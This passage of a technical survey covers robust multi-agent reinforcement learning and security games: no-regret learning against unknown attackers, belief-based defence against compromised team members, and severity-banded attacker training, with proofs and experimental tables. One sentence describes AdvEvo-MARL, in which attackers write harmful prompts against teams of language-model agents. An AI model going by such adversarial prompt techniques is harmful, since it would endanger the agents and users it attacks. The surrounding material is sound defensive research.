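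In this model, the defender commits to a mixed strategy in each of T rounds, and an attacker of random type plays its best response. The defender's regret is the total reward it loses compared with using the best fixed commitment in every round. Learning succeeds, and is called "no-regret", if the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. Earlier work on this problem assumed the defender knew the payoffs of every possible attacker type.

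Whether no-regret learning is possible depends on what the defender sees after each attack. Bollini and colleagues conclude that it is unattainable if the defender sees only the attacker's action. More exactly, they show that for any learning algorithm there is a small game in which the regret grows exponentially with L, the number of bits needed to write down the attackers' payoffs, over a similarly large number of rounds. For 32-bit payoffs, they give a regret on the order of 2⁶⁴. That figure is uncertain because their proof drops a constant from the exponent, but the growth is still exponential.

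The proof constructs a game in which the defender can find a good strategy only by luck. The defender has three actions, so its possible mixes form a triangle, which the proof divides into a huge number of small triangles. If the defender's mix lies in one particular small triangle, every attacker type takes an action that earns the defender 1. Any mix outside it earns 0. There are three equally likely attacker types, and outside the winning triangle each always takes a different one of three harmful actions, so a defender who sees only actions sees each harmful action a third of the time. These observations don't show where the winning triangle is, and each attempt rules out at most six triangles.

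The defender avoids this obstacle if it also sees the type. A known type's response shows the defender which edge of the winning triangle it is on the wrong side of, and so which direction to search. Bollini and colleagues use this in an algorithm that runs in stages, halving the tolerance ε from one stage to the next.

1. The defender uses any remaining commitment for about 1/ε² rounds and counts how often each type appears. It sets aside types too rare to matter at this tolerance.
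2. For each newly found type it maps the commitments at which that type changes its response. To test a commitment, it repeats it until the type appears, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
3. It discards every commitment that the results show to be too far from the best, and halves ε.

A stage with tolerance ε lasts about 1/ε² rounds, and the defender loses an amount proportional to ε in each, so the stage adds about 1/ε to the regret. By round T the tolerance has fallen to roughly 1/√T, and the total regret is of order √T. Over a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to a tenth. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even if it knows all the payoffs. The regret grows exponentially with the number of defender actions, which is unavoidable even with a single attacker type. The method could suit a guard with two or three targets, but not a game like the airport's,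 with 784 defender actions.

A defender who rarely learns who attacked is between these two cases. If investigators identify a random one per cent of attackers, the defender can run the same algorithm on those rounds alone. Each stage then takes about 100 times as long, and the calculation above gives about ten times as much regret after the same number of rounds. But identification is seldom random. If careless intruders are easier to identify than careful ones, the defender will learn the preferences of careless intruders and underestimate how common careful ones are.

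The guard's game is easier than the one in the proof because he could learn from the attackers' actions alone. The share of attacks on target 1 falls from all to half at c = 1/3 and from half to none at c = 5/7. He would need to see many attacks at several values of c to find these points, though, and a defender whose system is attacked once a year will not see enough of them. The maximin choice of c = 0.625 requires no knowledge of the attackers' preferences, and in this game the guard loses only 0.18 a night more with it than with the best commitment against X and Y.

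## Training a team when any member may be compromised

The methods for small games need a reward or Q-value for every pair of actions in every state. A team of robots has far too many states for that, and each robot sees only part of the situation. The defender of such a team instead trains neural networks alongside the attackers they will face. The method that Li and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, assumes that every attacker's goal is to minimise the team's reward. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) replaces this single goal with a continuum of possible goals.

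### One hidden victim per episode

Li and colleagues start from a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), in which N agents share one reward and each acts on its own history of observations and actions. They add a type θᵢ for each agent, which is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if an attacker controls it. Nature draws the types θ = (θ₁, …, θ_N) before the episode begins, and they stay fixed until it ends.

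At each step, every agent's policy proposes an action aᵢ. For an honest agent this is also the action that takes effect. For a victim agent, the attacker's action xᵢ replaces it, so the executed action is

āᵢ = (1 − θᵢ) · aᵢ + θᵢ · xᵢ.

The next state and the reward depend only on the executed actions. The attacker knows θ, can choose any action its victim could have chosen, and receives the negative of the team's reward. "Byzantine" in the paper's title is a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. The model covers malfunctions as well as attacks, because a broken robot cannot do more harm than an attacker who controls it completely.

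In the experiments, half of the episodes have no victim and the other half have exactly one, with each agent equally likely to be it. Few real teams come under attack half the time, so these probabilities are better read as a training mix than as a forecast. Allowing at most one victim also keeps the number of types small, and Li and colleagues note that the time needed to train the attackers grows in proportion to that number. However, the model leaves out an attacker who controls two agents, or who moves from one agent to another during an episode.

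### Acting on the prior or on beliefs

Li and colleagues define two equilibria. In the ex ante version, which they attribute to earlier work on robust teams, the honest agents maximise the objective given earlier for a single defender, the worst case against each type averaged over the prior p(θ). In the ex interim version, each agent i replaces the prior with its belief after its own history hᵢ:

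max over π of Σ_θ b(θ | hᵢ) · [ min over σ(θ) of V(π, σ(θ), θ) ],

where π now stands for the policies of the whole team and V counts the reward from that point on. Beliefs and policies must also meet the two conditions of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The minimum is inside the sum in both cases because the attacker knows which agent it controls and can prepare a separate attack for each. Moving the minimum outside the sum would model a weaker attacker than the real one, because it would have to use the same attack for every type.

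Beliefs can greatly improve an agent's score in one of the paper's test games, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score a point by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. Suppose the agents have a convention that earns a point in every round when both follow it. An honest agent believes its partner is compromised with probability b. If it follows the convention, it scores with probability 1 − b, since an attacker would always prevent the point. If it chooses its action by tossing a coin, it scores half the time whatever its partner does. It should therefore follow the convention when b is below 1/2 and toss a coin when b is above 1/2.

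Under the training prior, each agent is the victim with probability 0.25. An honest agent therefore starts with b = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and follows the convention. If the agents never update b, they score 100 in an episode without an attacker and 0 in an episode with one, an average of 50. Agents that knew the types would score 100 and 50, an average of 75. Bayesian updating comes very close to this average against an attacker that spoils the match from the first round. An honest partner would never break the convention, so one mismatch identifies the attacker. The honest agent loses that round and expects 49.5 points from the other 99.

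When b is above 1/2, the honest agent has to randomise, like the guard with two doors, because the attacker can spoil any fixed choice. MADDPG, a popular algorithm for training teams, produces deterministic policies, so Li and colleagues advise against building their method on it.

They prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist when randomisation is allowed. The proof treats the attacker's interference as uncertainty about how the environment responds to the team's actions, so it can extend a theorem by Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall on games with uncertain rewards and transitions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a set of policies that are all best responses to one another. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted and bounded rewards, and policies that do not depend on the time step. It also relies on a convergence result that assumes finitely many possible beliefs,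 although beliefs are probabilities and can vary continuously.

An equilibrium guaranteed by this kind of existence proof can still be poor. In the matrix game, two honest agents who both toss coins are in equilibrium even when each is certain that the other is honest. If one tosses a coin, the expected score is 50 whatever the other does, although together they could score 100.

### The training algorithm

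The method is an actor-critic algorithm. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow from the team's actions, and the policy networks, or actors, shift towards actions that the critic rates highly. Li and colleagues call the critic's target the robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation. For executed actions ā it reads

Q(s, ā, b) = R(s, ā) + γ · max over π, min over σ of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, ā) · Σ_θ b′(θ) · Σ_ā′ π̄(ā′ | h′, b′, θ) · Q(s′, ā′, b′).

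Here h′ and b′ are the history and belief one step later, and π̄ combines the two sides' policies, using σ for the victim and π for everyone else. Like an ordinary Bellman equation, this one adds the present reward to the discounted value of what follows, but it averages that future value over the types, weighted by the updated belief, and assumes that the attacker does as much harm as it can for each type. Each agent has its own belief and so its own Q. A second form of the equation evaluates the actions the agents intended, before the attacker replaces any of them.

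If the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite and beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly, repeated updates with this equation converge to the optimal Q. Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate Q functions by at most γ, so all starting points lead to the same solution. This result applies to tables of values, but the algorithm uses a network instead.

Two policy gradients tell the actors how to change. For an honest agent the gradient is

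E[ (1 − θᵢ) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, bᵢ) · Q(s, ā, bᵢ) ],

and for the attacker it is

E[ −θᵢ · ∇ log σᵢ(xᵢ | hᵢ, θ) · Q(s, ā, bᵢ) ].

The factors 1 − θᵢ and θᵢ ensure that agent i's experience trains only the attacker when agent i is the victim, and only the honest policy otherwise. The minus sign makes the attacker favour actions that lower the team's reward. In a team of four, half of the episodes have one victim, so only an eighth of the agents' experience trains the attacker.

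Each agent also needs a belief. Bayes' rule requires the probability of every observed action under each type, and an agent in operation does not know the policy its attacker is using. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to estimate the types from an agent's history. In training the true types are available because the simulator drew them. The loss for one agent's type is

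−θ · log b − (1 − θ) · log(1 − b).

Suppose the agent in question was compromised in a fraction q of the training episodes with a certain history. The average loss for predicting b after that history is −q log b − (1 − q) log(1 − b), which is lowest at b = q. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the Bayesian belief, but only for the prior and the attackers used in training. If a new attacker behaves differently, the same history can imply a different probability of compromise, and the network cannot correct for this once its weights are frozen.

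The parts fit together as follows.

1. The simulator draws the types from the prior.
2. The agents play an episode. Each honest agent feeds its history to the belief network and chooses an action from its policy, given the resulting belief. The attacker chooses the victim's actions.
3. The algorithm stores the episode together with the true types.
4. It updates the attacker.
5. In every fifth or tenth iteration, depending on the task, it also updates the honest policy, the critic and the belief network.

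The attacker learns faster because the equation takes a minimum over attacks inside a maximum over policies, so the honest policy should improve against a near-worst attack on its current version. If the attacker lagged behind, the team would learn to beat an opponent that did not yet exploit its weaknesses. The implementation builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the standard algorithm PPO, and all agents share one set of policy weights.

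### What the convergence theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that these updates converge with probability 1 to an ex interim equilibrium, under the following conditions.

- The learning rates shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The honest policy's rate becomes negligible compared with the attacker's, after allowing for how often each gets to learn.
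- Q changes smoothly, and the policy parameters stay bounded.
- Training visits every state and action under every type infinitely often.
- Errors in the critic and the beliefs average out to zero.
- There is a globally stable equilibrium, meaning one that learning approaches from any starting point.

The experiments do not meet the first two conditions, because they use fixed learning rates. A higher rate for the attacker often made training unstable, so Li and colleagues gave both sides the same rate and updated the attacker more often, ten times for each update of the honest policy in the matrix game and five times in the other tasks. The attacker still learns faster, but the ratio stays fixed instead of tending to infinity, as the theorem requires. They argue that the change is consistent with their proof because only the expected update matters. This justifies updating the honest policy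 less often, but not using fixed rates.

The last condition is harder to satisfy than the others and can fail even in very small games. In the matrix game, two honest agents can agree on either of two actions in the state that rewards a match. Both agreements are equilibria, and agents who have nearly settled on one will not drift to the other, so neither attracts every starting point. A neural network's errors also need not average out to zero. The theorem therefore only gives reason to expect the scheme to work in favourable cases, and Li and colleagues call its assumptions numerous and hard to realise in practice. Proving that networks converge after a finite amount of training remains an open problem. *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints* has a stronger theoretical basis in one respect, because it proves that its model has a unique minimax value instead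 of assuming a stable equilibrium.

### Three tasks and eleven attacks

The main experiments used the matrix game, the foraging game Level-Based Foraging, and a battle from StarCraft II. In the foraging game, four agents move on a 12 × 12 grid and have to work together to collect food. Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that a compromised agent could not win by standing in the way. In the StarCraft battle, four marines fight three enemy marines controlled by the game. With one marine compromised, three honest marines face three enemies, and the rules prevent the compromised marine from shooting its allies.

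They compared their method with five others. Plain MAPPO and MADDPG have no defence. M3DDPG trains against small worst-case changes to the other agents' actions, and RMAAC trains against false observations. The fifth is their own method without beliefs, which aims for the ex ante equilibrium. They also trained a policy that is told the true types, to indicate how much performance could improve with more accurate beliefs.

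Each method was trained from five random seeds. The tests then froze the networks, including the belief network, and attacked each agent in turn, which makes ten attacks on the two-agent game and 20 on each of the others for every setting. There were four kinds of attack:

- a new attacker trained by RL against the frozen policy, as in the work of Gleave and colleagues;
- an agent acting at random, as it might after a fault;
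- noise in one agent's observations, with a budget ε of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0;
- an attacker trained against one method and then used on another.

Li and colleagues report 11 attacks: one attacker trained against each of the seven policies, one random agent, and noise at three levels.

The belief-based policy came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks when it faced an attacker trained specifically to defeat it. That maximum is 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. The policy beat the five other methods by wide margins and did about as well as the policy that knew the types. Without an attacker, it scored about as much as plain MAPPO, so the protection barely reduced its reward.

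Li and colleagues also averaged the reward over all the attacks, and later added three more StarCraft battles.

| Task | Honest and compromised agents together | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Two agents | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | Four agents | 5.88% |
| StarCraft | Four marines against three | 25.45% |
| StarCraft | Two stalkers and four zealots against two stalkers and three zealots | 11.50% |
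| StarCraft | Four stalkers against five zealots | 43.18% |
| StarCraft | Six marines against six | 6.54% |

The gains are modest in some tasks partly because the average includes weak attacks that every method can handle. In the matrix game, luck also helps the other methods. When an attacker trained against one deterministic policy is used against another, the two policies may follow different conventions, and the attacker then accidentally scores points for the team.

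In two of the added battles, the belief network often could not tell a good stalker from a compromised one, and the team did worse than the one that knew the types. Stalkers fight at long range, and a good stalker retreats when short-range enemies approach. A compromised stalker also retreats, to stay alive and mislead its allies. In the battle of six marines against six, even a team that knew the types was not well protected. The original task, with five marines against six, is hard even without an attacker.

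### What the policy without beliefs lacked

Recordings of the StarCraft battles suggest why the methods differ. Good players use kiting, in which a unit steps back out of the enemy's range so that the enemy has to chase it, and focused fire, in which several units attack one enemy at a time. Teams trained with MAPPO and RMAAC used neither technique properly. A compromised member could easily mislead teams trained with MADDPG and M3DDPG. In one battle, the compromised marine walked away from the fighting and two honest marines followed it, leaving the third alone against three enemies.

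The team without beliefs sometimes kited successfully but spread its fire over two enemies. In one episode its kiting failed when the compromised marine moved forward and two half-healthy marines retreated as if an ally were coming to cover them. This exposed a badly damaged teammate, which the enemy destroyed at once. The belief-based team both kited and focused its fire, with a healthy marine moving forward to shield two weaker ones.

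Foraging produced a similar pattern. Agents trained with MAPPO walked to the food and waited for the compromised agent to help them, which it never did. Agents trained without beliefs often collected some food but at other times failed to coordinate. In the matrix game, the policy without beliefs randomised a little under attack, though much less than it should have. Li and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use hints about the types in its observations. With the belief network, the agent's estimated probability of an attack fell quickly to 0 when its partner was honest. When its partner was compromised, the estimate rose to 1 and the agent then randomised. This policy scored slightly below 50 points under attack because the belief took some rounds to change.

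These results don't fully separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of memory. According to the published settings, the belief network is recurrent and the policy network is not, so removing the belief network may also have removed most of the policy's ability to remember what its teammates had done. A recurrent policy trained on the same mixture of episodes, with no explicit belief, might also learn to track the types. Comparing it with the belief-based policy would show how much the estimated probabilities add.

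RMAAC withstood the noisy observations it was trained for, but not an attacker who controlled an agent's actions. More surprisingly, the belief-based policy withstood both, although it had never met noisy observations in training. False observations affect the team only through the actions of the agent that receives them, and its teammates had learned to cope with an agent that might do anything. Li and colleagues also compared how far noise shifted the agent's own action probabilities with and without disturbing the belief, and found no sign that the belief network was responsible for the robustness. They still list false observations, altered rewards and altered physics among the threats the method was not designed for.

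### The claim that beliefs are at least as good as the prior

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using beliefs. They claim that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante policy "as time goes to infinity", meaning that it earns at least as much against every type. The proof has three steps.

1. As observations accumulate, the belief b(θ | h) converges to certainty about the true type.
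2. A policy that is optimal for this belief is then optimal against the true type, so no other policy earns more against it.
3. The ex ante policy is one of those other policies.

The result depends on the first step, that beliefs converge. Li and colleagues justify it by the consistency of Bayes' rule, given a finite list of types that all have positive prior probability. The types must also produce different observations, because if a compromised agent behaved exactly like an honest one, the belief would never move from its starting value. The argument therefore leaves open whether beliefs converge against an attacker that hides on purpose. The second step requires the honest agents to reach the best joint policy, but the existence proof shows only that there is an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Agents that trust each other completely but still choose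 by coin toss would do worse than an ex ante team that follows the convention.

The claim compares rewards in the episode that actually occurs, and Li and colleagues warn that the ex ante policy's expected reward can look higher. In the two-sensor plant, a defender that acts on the prior has an expected reward of 9.0 but receives 0 if type A occurs. A defender that has identified type A has an expected reward of only 8, and it receives 8.

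The theorem also does not cover the period before the belief has settled, when an attacker may do most of its damage. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the StarCraft tasks, rewards after the first 100 steps have about 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so an advantage that appeared only then would add almost nothing to the discounted return. The evidence that beliefs help earlier comes from the experiments, in which one attacker at a time controlled a single agent from the first step to the last.

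## Training against attackers whose goal is unknown

Li and colleagues train a team to learn which of its members to suspect, but every attacker in training aims to minimize the team's reward. Kazari and Dán keep the single hidden victim and the learned beliefs but allow the attacker to have other goals. Their method, BATPAL, trains one team against several attackers that differ in how much harm they do.

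### Objections to a single worst-case attacker

Kazari and Dán have three objections to training against one worst-case attacker. The first is that real attackers may have a different goal, so the defender may give up reward for no reason. In the matching game of Li and colleagues, an honest agent that is sure its partner is compromised tosses a coin and scores 50 out of 100. If the attacker spoils only one round in five, the agent would score 80 by following the convention. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, give practical reasons to expect weaker attacks. An intruder may have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere, and the best attack is hard to learn.

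Kazari and Dán also note that gradient training improves an attacker in small steps, so it can stop at an attack that no small change would make more harmful, even if a very different attack would be far worse. Their results include an example from 2s3z, a StarCraft battle in which two stalkers and three zealots face an equal force. The team trained by the method of Li and colleagues won 20 per cent of battles against the attacker it had trained with, but only 7 per cent against a BATPAL-trained attacker that had never faced this team in training. The BATPAL attacker did more harm than the original one in all four main test tasks.

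A policy can overfit to the one attacker it was trained against. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that retraining against one strong attack can even make a policy weaker against others.

### Evidence that varied attackers help

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate overfitting with a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker pushes it from the north or south. If the push at a given spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and a push from the south can then topple it. Their remedy, RAP, trains the robot alongside a population of attackers and draws one at random for each run. The attackers differ only because their networks start from different random weights and learn from different runs. On simulated walking robots, new attackers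 could easily exploit a policy trained against a single attacker, while policies trained with RAP performed better both against new attackers and under changes in friction and mass.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* varies the strength of a single kind of attack on the observations of a simulated running robot. Policies trained at one strength worked at that strength but not at much lower or higher ones. Training at random strengths protected policies over a wider range. The best results came from adjusting the strength at every step so that a set share of the gap between the reward under the worst attack and the reward without an attack remained achievable. With that share at 60 per cent, the policy beat those trained at random strengths, both without an attack and at every strength tested. The comparison used three training runs per setting.

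A single attacker can also supply some variety by mixing its current behaviour with its past behaviour, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), the defenders are teams of language-model agents and the attackers write harmful prompts. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 12 per cent less often after training against attackers that kept learning than after training against static attackers. The learning attackers' prompts became both more varied and stronger, so the result does not isolate the effect of variety.

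### From goals to severity bands

In Kazari and Dán's model, each agent has a type from 0 to 1. A type 0 agent is honest, a type 1 agent tries to minimise the team's reward, and each number in between stands for some other goal. The numbers are only labels, so types 0.50 and 0.51 may have nothing in common, and there would be no point in dividing the range into equal parts. The honest agents can't see an attacker's goal and can only observe what it does and how the team's reward changes.

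Kazari and Dán therefore sort attacks by the harm they do to a fixed team. They first train a cooperative team with no attacker and call its policy π₀ the reference policy. Let Vmax be its expected reward without an attack, and let Vmin be the lowest expected reward to which an attacker controlling a given victim can reduce it. If an attack ρ leaves the reference team with V(π₀, ρ), its severity is

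η(ρ) = [Vmax − V(π₀, ρ)] / (Vmax − Vmin).

A harmless attack has severity 0 and the worst attack has severity 1. For 2s3z, Kazari and Dán use Vmax = 15.3 and Vmin = 4. An attack that leaves the reference team with a reward of 9 therefore has severity

(15.3 − 9) / (15.3 − 4) = 6.3 / 11.3 ≈ 0.56.

They then cut the range of severities into K equal bands. With K = 4, this attack belongs to band 3, which runs from 0.50 to 0.75 and contains the attacks that leave the reference team with between 6.825 and 9.65. A type in the reduced game is either a victim paired with a band or no attacker, so a team of five with four bands has 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 types.

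Within each band, the team prepares for the attack that does it the most harm. If b(z | hᵢ) is agent i's belief in type z after its history hᵢ, and Π_z is the set of attacks in that type, the agent maximises

Σ_z b(z | hᵢ) · [ min over ρ in Π_z of V(π, ρ) ].

Bernhard and Knoll's planner has the same structure, but it divides a physical quantity instead of the amount of harm. With K = 1, all attacks on a victim fall into one band and the method reduces to Li and colleagues' method.

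Every band contains at least one attack if the agents can see the full state. An attacker can carry out the worst attack with probability α at each step and otherwise follow the reference policy. As α rises from 0 to 1, the reference team's reward falls continuously from Vmax to Vmin, so it passes through every band.

With this approach, the defender doesn't have to write a payoff function for each goal. A thief who diverts output falls into the band that matches the harm he happens to cause. But attackers who behave very differently can end up in the same band.

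Kazari and Dán also prove a minimum difference in behaviour between attacks from different bands. They measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities. With four bands, the 2s3z values and the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the proven minimum is at most about 0.0005. Even attackers that behave almost identically could satisfy it, so the case for using bands depends on the experiments.

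### What the regret bound covers

Suppose the defender knows the victim and the band k, and uses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that band. If all agents see the full state, Kazari and Dán prove that its regret against any attack in the band is at most

k(Vmax − Vmin) / K.

For 2s3z with four bands, the bounds are 2.825, 5.65, 8.475 and 11.3. With a single band, the bound would be 11.3 for every attack, even a mild one.

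The proof takes three steps.

1. No policy can earn more than Vmax against the attack.
2. The chosen policy earns at least its worst-case value over the band, because the attack is in the band.
3. That worst-case value is at least as high as the reference policy's, which is at least Vmax − k(Vmax − Vmin)/K by the definition of severity.

The third step also shows that the reference policy, which has no defence, meets the same bound, because an attack in band k lowers its performance by at most k/K of the range. The bound therefore does not show that training against the bands is better than having no defence. It does rule out the danger that the team might do worse against a mild attack than an undefended team could, which is a risk of preparing only for the worst attack.

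The bound also does not apply directly to the trained team, because that team has one policy for all types and must infer the victim and the band from its StarCraft agents' partial view of the battlefield.

### Keeping an attacker inside its band

The attacker for band 3 should do as much harm as possible to the current team while its severity stays between 0.50 and 0.75. Severity depends on the harm the attacker does to the reference team, so it also has to play in a second environment, where its teammates follow the reference policy. Ordinary constrained RL measures the reward and the constraint on the same runs, whereas this version, which Kazari and Dán call externally constrained, measures them in separate environments.

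Let V₁ be the current team's expected reward and V₀ the reference team's, and let l and h be the limits of the band. The attacker minimises

V₁ − λ log(V₀ − l) − λ log(h − V₀).

The last two terms form a log barrier. They grow without limit as V₀ approaches either end of the band, so an attacker that minimises the whole expression stays away from both ends. The barrier pushes V₀ upwards with a strength of

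λ [ 1/(V₀ − l) − 1/(h − V₀) ],

where a negative value is a push downwards. For band 3 in 2s3z, l is 6.825 and h is 9.65, and Kazari and Dán set λ to 0.1. The push is zero in the middle of the band, about 0.53 at V₀ = 7.0 and about 1.3 at V₀ = 6.9.

The algorithm has to estimate V₀ from a limited number of episodes, and because the push rises steeply near the edge, a small error there changes it a great deal. Kazari and Dán prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the method converges if the attacker starts inside its band, the algorithm collects enough episodes, and the step sizes adapt to the distance from the edge. It converges to an attack that no small permitted change would improve much, so it may still miss the worst attack in the band.

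Those step sizes take a lot of computation, so the experiments use the clipped update from PPO, which discourages large changes to the attacker's action probabilities in a single update. This makes a noisy estimate less likely to move the attacker out of its band. If V₀ does leave the band or comes too close to an edge, the algorithm ignores V₁ and moves V₀ back towards the middle. The convergence proof does not cover this version.

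Each training iteration then proceeds as follows.

1. The simulator draws a type from a uniform prior.
2. The current team plays a batch of episodes, with the attacker for that band controlling the victim if there is one.
3. The same attacker plays another batch with the reference team.
4. The algorithm updates the critics, the belief network, the team's policy and the attacker it has just used.

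Each of the four bands has one attacking network, shared by all victims, so an iteration updates at most one of the four. With the same learning rate on both sides, each attacker therefore learns more slowly than the team. Li and colleagues had the attacker learn faster than the team, so that the team would face something close to the worst attack. Kazari and Dán's attackers may therefore be some way from the worst in their bands. However, their arrangement limits the extra training time, which was 10 to 19 per cent more than with Li and colleagues' method for the same number of environment steps.

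### Ten attacks on four tasks

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four bands on Level-Based Foraging with five agents, a navigation task called Spread with three agents, and two StarCraft battles, 2s3z and the ten-agent MMM. They compared it with plain MAPPO and three robust methods: Li and colleagues' EIR-MAPPO; RAP, adapted to teams; and Gen-Maxmin, from *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, which trains against an attacker that controls its victim only half the time. They also trained a separate defender against each attack and gave it the type it was facing.

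The ten attack policies were the four band attackers, one attacker trained against each of the three robust methods, and three attackers that none of the methods had been trained against. Of these three, ACT minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to behave normally, DYN-2 more than DYN-1. Each attacker controlled each agent in turn for 50 episodes. The table gives the share of battles won in 2s3z.

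| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Severity 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Severity 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Severity 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Severity 4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| EIR-MAPPO's attacker | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
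| Gen-Maxmin's attacker | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| RAP's attacker | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Against the severity-4 attacker, BATPAL won 70 per cent of battles, EIR-MAPPO 7 per cent and the informed defender 73 per cent. With 250 battles per figure, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so BATPAL and the informed defender did about equally well here. Without an attack, BATPAL did as well as any other trained team.

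BATPAL did worse against milder attacks. At severity 2 it won 55 per cent, while the informed defender won 94 per cent. At severity 1 it did worse than Gen-Maxmin and RAP, which also each did better than BATPAL against their own attackers. Gen-Maxmin's lead at severity 1 is unsurprising, because an attacker with half control is mild. BATPAL may have more trouble with mild attacks because they look more like honest play. Kazari and Dán cite earlier work in which less harmful attacks also made the victim's behaviour less abnormal.

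Across the four tasks, BATPAL scored highest of the five uninformed methods in 29 of the 40 combinations of task and attack. Kazari and Dán write that it "almost always" beats the robust methods on the attacks those methods trained against, but by their figures it did so in only 7 of 12 cases. With two more StarCraft battles included, it did so in 9 of 18. In one of those two battles, with eleven marines, BATPAL tied with RAP against RAP's attacker and lost the other two comparisons. One of these losses was against EIR-MAPPO's attacker, where BATPAL won 29 per cent of the time and EIR-MAPPO won 51 per cent.

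They also trained a version for attackers who control three agents at once, treating the three as a single victim. There are 120 ways to choose three agents from ten, so four bands would give 480 types of attack. In MMM, this version won 44 per cent of battles when DYN-1 controlled two agents, compared with 27 per cent for the better of Gen-Maxmin and RAP. When ACT controlled three agents, no method won any battles.

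### How near to no regret

Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's performance as "near no-regret" in many cases, even against attacks it had not encountered before. They mean only that BATPAL scored almost as much as the defender who was told the attacker's type, which is not what the term means in the repeated games of Bollini and colleagues. The next table gives the difference between the two defenders' scores over the ten attacks on each task. The StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others run from 0 for the worst result on the task to 1 for the best.

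| Task | Average gap | Largest gap | Attacks with a gap of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1 of 10 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 0.10 | 8 of 10 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0.20 | 0.39 | 2 of 10 |
| StarCraft MMM | 0.04 | 0.08 | 6 of 10 |

The description suits Spread and MMM but not the other two tasks. Scaling makes the foraging gap look larger than it is. The unscaled rewards range only from 0.40 to 0.74, so the largest gap is about 0.10. However, BATPAL scored higher than the informed defender in three of the 40 cases, so the informed defender is not a true upper limit and the real regret may be larger than these gaps.

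Low regret against the attacks in a test is also weak evidence of good worst-case performance. In the two-sensor plant, a controller that relies on sensor A has no regret against type B but earns nothing against type A. Sun and Wang prove a related result for teams that see their planned actions, the rewards and the public state, but not what the attacker changed. In their example, two different situations fit a team's observations equally well. In at least one of them, the team's policies have a much lower worst-case value than the best policy, even though the team earns as much as the best policy could guarantee. Most of Kazari and Dán's ten attacks were trained against a different team, whereas *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) calls for attackers tuned to each defence.

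A defender who wants a guarantee on regret itself could use the method in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, which addresses false observations. The method trains a small set of policies and picks one at random for each episode, favouring those that have earned more. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that after T episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret compared with the best of n policies is at most 2H√(n log n / T). With five policies, this bound falls below a tenth of the maximum episode reward after about 3,200 episodes. The guarantee is useful for a system under frequent attack, while BATPAL can adapt within a single episode.

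### Which parts of the method matter

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with different parts removed or replaced. These are the win rates in 2s3z.

| Attack | Full method | No belief | True type supplied | No clipping for attackers | Four fixed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
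| Gen-Maxmin's attacker | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The version with four fixed attackers used dynamic attackers like DYN-1, trained with different balances between doing harm and avoiding detection. It did much worse than the full method, and Kazari and Dán conclude that diversity is necessary but not sufficient. However, the comparison changes two things, because the fixed attackers, unlike the band attackers, do not adapt as the team improves. Kazari and Dán attribute the lower scores of the version without clipping to the fact that its attackers can drift far outside their bands and no longer represent them.

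The number of bands also matters. The win rate against ACT was 0.16 with three bands, 0.72 with four and 0.79 with five. Changes on the other tasks were smaller and mostly in the same direction. More bands require more training, although in three of the four tasks the number of training steps needed grew more slowly than the number of bands.

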